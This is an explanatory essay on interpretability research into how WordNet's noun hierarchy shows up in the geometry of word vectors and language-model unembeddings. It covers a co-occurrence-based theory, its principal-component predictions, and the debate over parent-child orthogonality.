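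For years of the twentieth century, in layer 7 of GPT-2 small, the routes had the years in the right order but placed recent years further apart than earlier ones. Measuring each year by the logarithm of its distance from 2019, when GPT-2 was released, gave a correlation of 0.99. The mismatch with the calendar was therefore partly due to the choice of calendar time as the measure for comparison. WordNet path length may have a similar problem, because its links don't all represent the same difference in meaning.

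Modell and colleagues did not test WordNet or any other tree, and their theorem concerns continuous paths, whereas nouns are separate points. Still, one could link each noun to its nearest neighbours and compare the routes along these links with WordNet paths. The main difficulty would be shortcuts, because Modell and colleagues warn that a few wrong links can cause enormous errors in route length. If a model places *tablespoon* closer to *wooden spoon* than to *spoon*, this method would probably link the two siblings directly, bypassing their parent.

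## How word co-occurrence could produce the same geometry

Word vectors might follow WordNet simply because related words appear near each other in text. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) develops this idea into a mathematical theory. If words co-occur less often the further apart they are in WordNet, the strongest directions in word2vec vectors should separate broad categories, such as plants and animals, and weaker directions should separate finer ones. Vectors built from Wikipedia fit this pattern, and so do the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B. The theory also implies that distances between word vectors hardly grow once the words are more than three WordNet links apart, so a little noise can hide the differences between long WordNet paths.

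### Words closer in WordNet co-occur more often

Nava and Wyart counted co-occurrences in English Wikipedia after deleting every word that WordNet does not list as a noun. Two nouns co-occur if they are at most 16 positions apart in the remaining text, and closer pairs count for more. Let P_ij be the share of the total count that comes from words i and j together, and P_i the share that comes from word i with any partner. If nouns were scattered at random, P_ij would equal P_i·P_j. The normalised co-occurrence measures the departure from this:

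M_ij = 2(P_ij − P_i·P_j) / (P_ij + P_i·P_j)

It is 0 for a pair that co-occurs as often as chance predicts and 1 for a pair that co-occurs three times as often. It lies between −2 and 2.

To compare M with path length, they needed a tree with one word at each node. They kept 11,735 nouns that are single tokens in Gemma and assigned each to one synset. When a synset had several hypernyms, they kept the one on the longest route to the root, so *dog* stays under *canine* and loses its shorter route through *domestic animal*. They then removed the synsets without an eligible word and attached each remaining synset to its nearest remaining ancestor. In their running example, a small organism tree, this puts *bird* directly under *animal*.

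For each path length from 0 to 6, they sampled 5,000 pairs and averaged M. The average fell roughly exponentially, and they fitted

f(d) = 1.967 · e^(−1.235d)

where d is the path length. Each further link reduces the average to about 29 percent of its previous value. At one link, the formula corresponds to words that co-occur about 1.8 times as often as chance. At four links the excess over chance is only about 1 percent.

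The decline was similar with the original WordNet distances, so contracting the tree did not cause it. It also persisted among pairs whose closest shared ancestor is at the same depth, so path length matters even when the shared category is equally specific. But f describes averages, and individual pairs can differ from it a great deal.

### How the counts determine word2vec vectors

The Gram matrix of a set of word vectors is the table of their inner products, or dot products. The entry for *bird* and *fish* is the dot product of their two vectors, and the diagonal entry for *bird* is the squared length of its vector. Together these entries determine every distance:

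‖w_i − w_j‖² = G_ii + G_jj − 2G_ij

Since word2vec training raises the dot products of neighbouring words, the Gram matrix should reflect the co-occurrence counts. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, made this exact for an approximation of word2vec that trains and performs much like the original. In this approximation, training looks for the vectors that minimise

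Σ over i, j of (w_i · w_j − M_ij)²

With enough dimensions, the Gram matrix equals M except for the part with negative eigenvalues, which ordinary vectors cannot reproduce. Nava and Wyart discard that part and keep the 2,048 strongest remaining directions, matching the size of Gemma's vectors. Their "word2vec embeddings" are therefore calculated from the co-occurrence table, not taken from a trained word2vec model.

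Two words can have similar vectors even if they rarely appear together, because each vector also has to fit the word's co-occurrences with the rest of the vocabulary. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* with the months of the year, whose word vectors lie on a circle. After they removed all co-occurrences between months from the English Wikipedia counts, the months still formed a circle in the right order when the vectors had 1,000 dimensions. Co-occurrences with other seasonal words were enough to produce the circle, since *ski* occurs more with *December* and *beach* more with *August*. Similarly, *sparrow* and *eagle* could end up close together because both occur with *nest* and *wing*, but nobody has run the same deletion test on the WordNet hierarchy.

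### Broad branches separate before fine ones

The vectors' main directions of variation are their principal components. Each component gives every word one number, which is proportional to the word's coordinate along that direction. In mathematical terms it is an eigenvector of the Gram matrix, and its eigenvalue is the sum of the words' squared coordinates along it. Nava and Wyart prove what the components look like in a tree where every internal node has two children and M depends only on path length. Applying their fitted formula to the small organism tree gives these four strongest components:

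| Node | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | Component 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| organism | 0.48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| plant | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| animal | 0.47 | −0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| flower | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0 |
| tree | 0.28 | 0.39 | −0.71 | 0 |
| bird | 0.28 | −0.39 | 0 | 0.71 |
| fish | 0.28 | −0.39 | 0 | −0.71 |
| *Eigenvalue* | 3.47 | 2.71 | 1.80 | 1.80 |

Component 1 depends only on a node's depth. Component 2 separates the plant side from the animal side, and components 3 and 4 separate flower from tree and bird from fish.

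The tree's symmetry forces this arrangement. Swapping plant and animal, along with their branches, leaves all path lengths unchanged, so M stays the same too. The swap must then turn each component into one with the same eigenvalue. If no other component has that eigenvalue, the swap can only leave the component unchanged or reverse its signs. The signs reverse in component 2, so plant and animal have opposite values, as do the words below them, and organism, which the swap does not move, has the value 0. A component that no swap changes, such as component 1, must give the same value to all nodes at the same depth.

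Swapping only bird and fish works the same way. A component whose signs reverse under this swap must be zero on every other node, which gives component 4. Components 3 and 4 have equal eigenvalues because the plant and animal branches have the same shape. Any mixture of the two is therefore also a component, and real data may show such mixtures instead of clean splits.

The order of the eigenvalues follows from the decay. Component 1 comes first because every entry of M is positive, so the strongest component of M has the same sign on every word. The component that separates bird from fish has eigenvalue f(0) − f(2), or 1.80. A component with values only on plant and animal would have the same eigenvalue, since those two nodes are also 2 links apart. Including the four words below them raises it to 2.71, because words on the same side co-occur more than words on opposite sides. The theorem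 extends this reasoning to larger trees, where a higher split is always at least as strong as a lower one. It also covers trees with more than two children per node, provided all nodes at the same depth have the same number of children. WordNet's branches are irregular, so the result can only be approximate there.

### Distances keep their order but level off

The theory has a direct consequence for comparisons with path length. If the Gram matrix equals M and M depends only on path length, every word has the squared length f(0), and two words d links apart have the squared distance

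‖w_i − w_j‖² = 2(f(0) − f(d))

The table below is a calculation from the fitted formula, not a measurement:

| Path length | f(d) | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.572 | 2.79 |
| 2 | 0.166 | 3.60 |
| 3 | 0.048 | 3.84 |
| 4 | 0.014 | 3.91 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 3.93 |

The distances keep the right order but level off, as cosine distance can. They never exceed 3.93, and most of the increase comes from the first two links. In the ideal tree behind the distance probe, a path of four links has four times the squared distance of a single link, but here the ratio is only 1.4.

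Suppose noise shifts each squared distance independently, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A pair 2 links apart would then appear further apart than a pair 3 links apart about 5 percent of the time. The order would be wrong about 31 percent of the time for pairs 3 and 4 links apart, and about 44 percent for pairs 4 and 5 links apart, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. Most pairs of nouns in WordNet are more than 5 links apart, so the vectors could capture nearby relations well and still give a low correlation over all pairs.

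The broad components are less sensitive to noise because each combines evidence from many words. Telling whether a pair is 4 or 5 links apart depends on a difference of 0.01 in M, whereas the plant-animal component depends on all the co-occurrences within and between the two branches. This could be another reason Orhan and colleagues' plot of the mammals showed the large categories but not the individual links.

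This may also help explain why trained probes can score higher than comparisons of untransformed vectors. If squared distances in the seven-node tree matched path length exactly, the eigenvalue for the component separating plants from animals would be 3.7 times the one for the component separating birds from fish. With the fitted formula, it is only 1.5 times as large. A linear map can partly correct this by stretching the components for broad distinctions, which increases the distances between widely separated nodes.

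### Tests on sampled three-level trees

To test the theorem beyond a single example, Nava and Wyart searched their contracted hierarchy for 15-node perfect binary trees, which have three levels below the root. They found 21 root words with such trees, including *organism* and *cognition*, and sampled up to 5,000 trees per root. For each tree, they compared the Gram matrix predicted by the fitted formula with that of the words' actual vectors.

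Components with equal eigenvalues can mix, so matching them one by one would be unreliable. They instead took the k strongest components from each matrix and measured how far the two sets span the same space:

g(k) = (1/k) · ‖UᵀV‖²

The columns of U are the k components from the real vectors, the columns of V are the k predicted components, and the double bars stand for the sum of squared entries. The result is 1 if the two sets span the same space. For random components it averages k/15, which is 0.2 when k is 3.

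Two shuffled baselines served as controls for the scores. One shuffled vectors across the whole vocabulary. The other shuffled only the 15 vectors within a tree, which is a stricter control because it keeps the same words and their similarities. It would also preserve a component that is nearly constant across words, so such a component alone could not raise the scores above this baseline.

Both the word2vec vectors and Gemma's unembedding vectors aligned with the prediction substantially better than the shuffled ones. Replacing the exponential formula with a power law gave a similar result. The result also held for most of the 144 roots that have smaller trees with two levels below the root. However, the thousands of trees under one root share many words, so they amount to far fewer independent tests.

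Nava and Wyart first centred and whitened Gemma's unembedding vectors. Whitening rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction over the whole vocabulary. Alignment remained well above the baselines when they only centred the vectors.

Next-token prediction helps explain why vectors from a language model match a theory of word2vec. The model has to give similar scores to words that follow similar texts, and the simplest way is to give those words similar unembedding vectors. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) analyses a simplified next-token predictor and likewise finds that concepts emerge as principal components of the training data's statistics. The test on Gemma adds evidence that the pattern also holds in a full-sized network trained on 3 trillion tokens.

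### Orthogonal steps from parent to child

An earlier account explains hierarchical geometry by what the vectors do. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, begin with the model's output. Adding a vector v to the final activation changes the log odds of word y₁ against word y₀ by

v · (g(y₁) − g(y₀))

where g(y) is the whitened unembedding vector of y. A vector that stands for *animal* should make animal words more likely, but it should not favour birds over mammals. It must therefore be orthogonal to the difference between the vectors for *bird* and *mammal*. Park and colleagues prove from requirements of this kind that

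bird = animal + a step orthogonal to animal

These vectors represent whole categories, not the words *bird* and *animal*. To estimate one, Park and colleagues took all the words below a synset and looked for a direction along which those words have a high average and little spread. They did this for 593 noun synsets with at least 50 words each in Gemma 2B's vocabulary. Held-out words had values of about 1 along their category's vector, as expected, and random words had values of about 0. The cosine between a parent's vector and the step from it to its child's vector was close to 0. Llama 3 8B gave largely similar results.

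They also calculated the effect of adding a vector to the activation. Moving from plant to animal raised the log odds of animal words against plant words by 5.1 on average, while the log odds of reptiles against mammals changed by only −0.06. Individual pairs of reptile and mammal words shifted more, with a standard deviation of 1.2. The calculation used the same words that were used to estimate the vectors, so it is a weaker check than a test on new words.

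Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that near-orthogonality is expected in such a space. The cosine between two random vectors in 2,048 dimensions has a standard deviation of only about 0.02, and whitening brings a vocabulary's vectors even closer to right angles. The paper reports similar plots for emotion words, for nonsensical categories, and for a random matrix in place of the trained unembeddings.

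Park replied that the emotion plot never estimated a vector for joy. With that vector included, the cosine between sadness and the step from joy to sadness was 0.68, so the two were far from orthogonal. In the paper's new baselines, replacing the true parent with a random synset moved the cosine well away from 0. This makes sense because the step between an unrelated child and parent mostly points away from the parent.

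Orthogonality remained when the words were shuffled, because a child category's words are all among its parent's words. For example, if 10 of 50 mutually orthogonal vectors of length 1 belong to a child category, the average of all 50 has a squared length of 1/50, and its dot product with the average of the 10 is also 1/50. The difference between the child's average and the parent's is therefore exactly orthogonal to the parent's average, whatever the words mean.

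To remove this effect, Park and colleagues estimated each category from an independently chosen 70 percent of its words. In the example, the parent's sample would then include only about 70 percent of the child's sampled words, and the cosine would fall to about −0.14. The cosines for shuffled words did become clearly negative, while those for Gemma's real vectors stayed near 0. The objection applies to some of the original evidence, but it does not explain this difference between shuffled and real vectors.

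### The same pattern from co-occurrence alone

Nava and Wyart ran this 70 percent test on artificial vectors built from the fitted formula f(d). These vectors do not come from a language model, and their construction does not require a direction for *animal* to leave the odds of birds and mammals unchanged. The steps from parent to child were still close to orthogonal to the parent, while steps from randomly chosen parents were not. The agreement is approximate, with more variation than in Gemma, and the theory does not predict exact orthogonality even without noise.

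Orthogonality appears here only after averaging over a category. For single words, the formula gives a cosine of −0.60 between the vector for *animal* and the step from *animal* to *bird*, because the two words' dot product is only 0.57. With averages, the step is orthogonal to the animal vector whenever birds have the same average dot product with that vector as animals in general do. This is approximately true when all the branches of a category relate to it in roughly the same way. Park and colleagues' result could therefore hold even if distances between individual words follow path length poorly.

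The artificial vectors are built from WordNet distances, so they already contain the hierarchy. They show that a decay in co-occurrence is sufficient to produce the pattern. The evidence that real text has enough of this decay comes from the Wikipedia counts and the tests with the sampled trees.

### How much the theory explains

The theory explains fixed vectors well for words with one assigned sense. Nava and Wyart set aside ambiguity by placing each word at a single node, but the Wikipedia counts for *plant* still include uses that mean a factory. Context can separate such uses, as Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues show with *May*, which is also a verb. When the prompt made clear that it meant the month, the activations for the months formed a better circle in later layers. Pairwise counts over a whole corpus cannot explain a change that depends on the prompt.

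Nava and Wyart also tested activations from halfway through Gemma and Llama 3.2 1B, giving each model one word at a time. These activations aligned with the theory better than the shuffled baselines did, but much less well than the unembedding vectors. This is a rough check, because they tried only one layer and one simple prompt per model. Still, co-occurrence alone does not explain why Orhan and colleagues' probes scored higher in the middle layers than at the input. Co-occurrence is more consistent with fastText's weak results on distant hypernyms, since words four or more links apart co-occur hardly more often than unrelated ones.

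Nava and Wyart conclude that the geometry may be useful to a model but does not arise because it is useful. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that usefulness isn't needed to explain the pattern in fixed vectors. A model can still use structure it acquired from word statistics. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues point to studies in which models add months using circular arrangements and complete analogies using similar structures. Geometry in the unembedding vectors must have some effect on behaviour because these vectors determine the output probabilities. If *bird* and *fish* share a component, any activation along it makes both words more likely.

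A deletion experiment like the one with the months could show more directly where the hierarchy comes from. One could remove every passage in which a noun occurs near one of its WordNet relatives, train a small model on the remaining text, and probe its middle layers. If the hierarchy survived, it could not come from direct co-occurrence between relatives, though it could still come from words that occur near both relatives, such as *nest* and *wing*.
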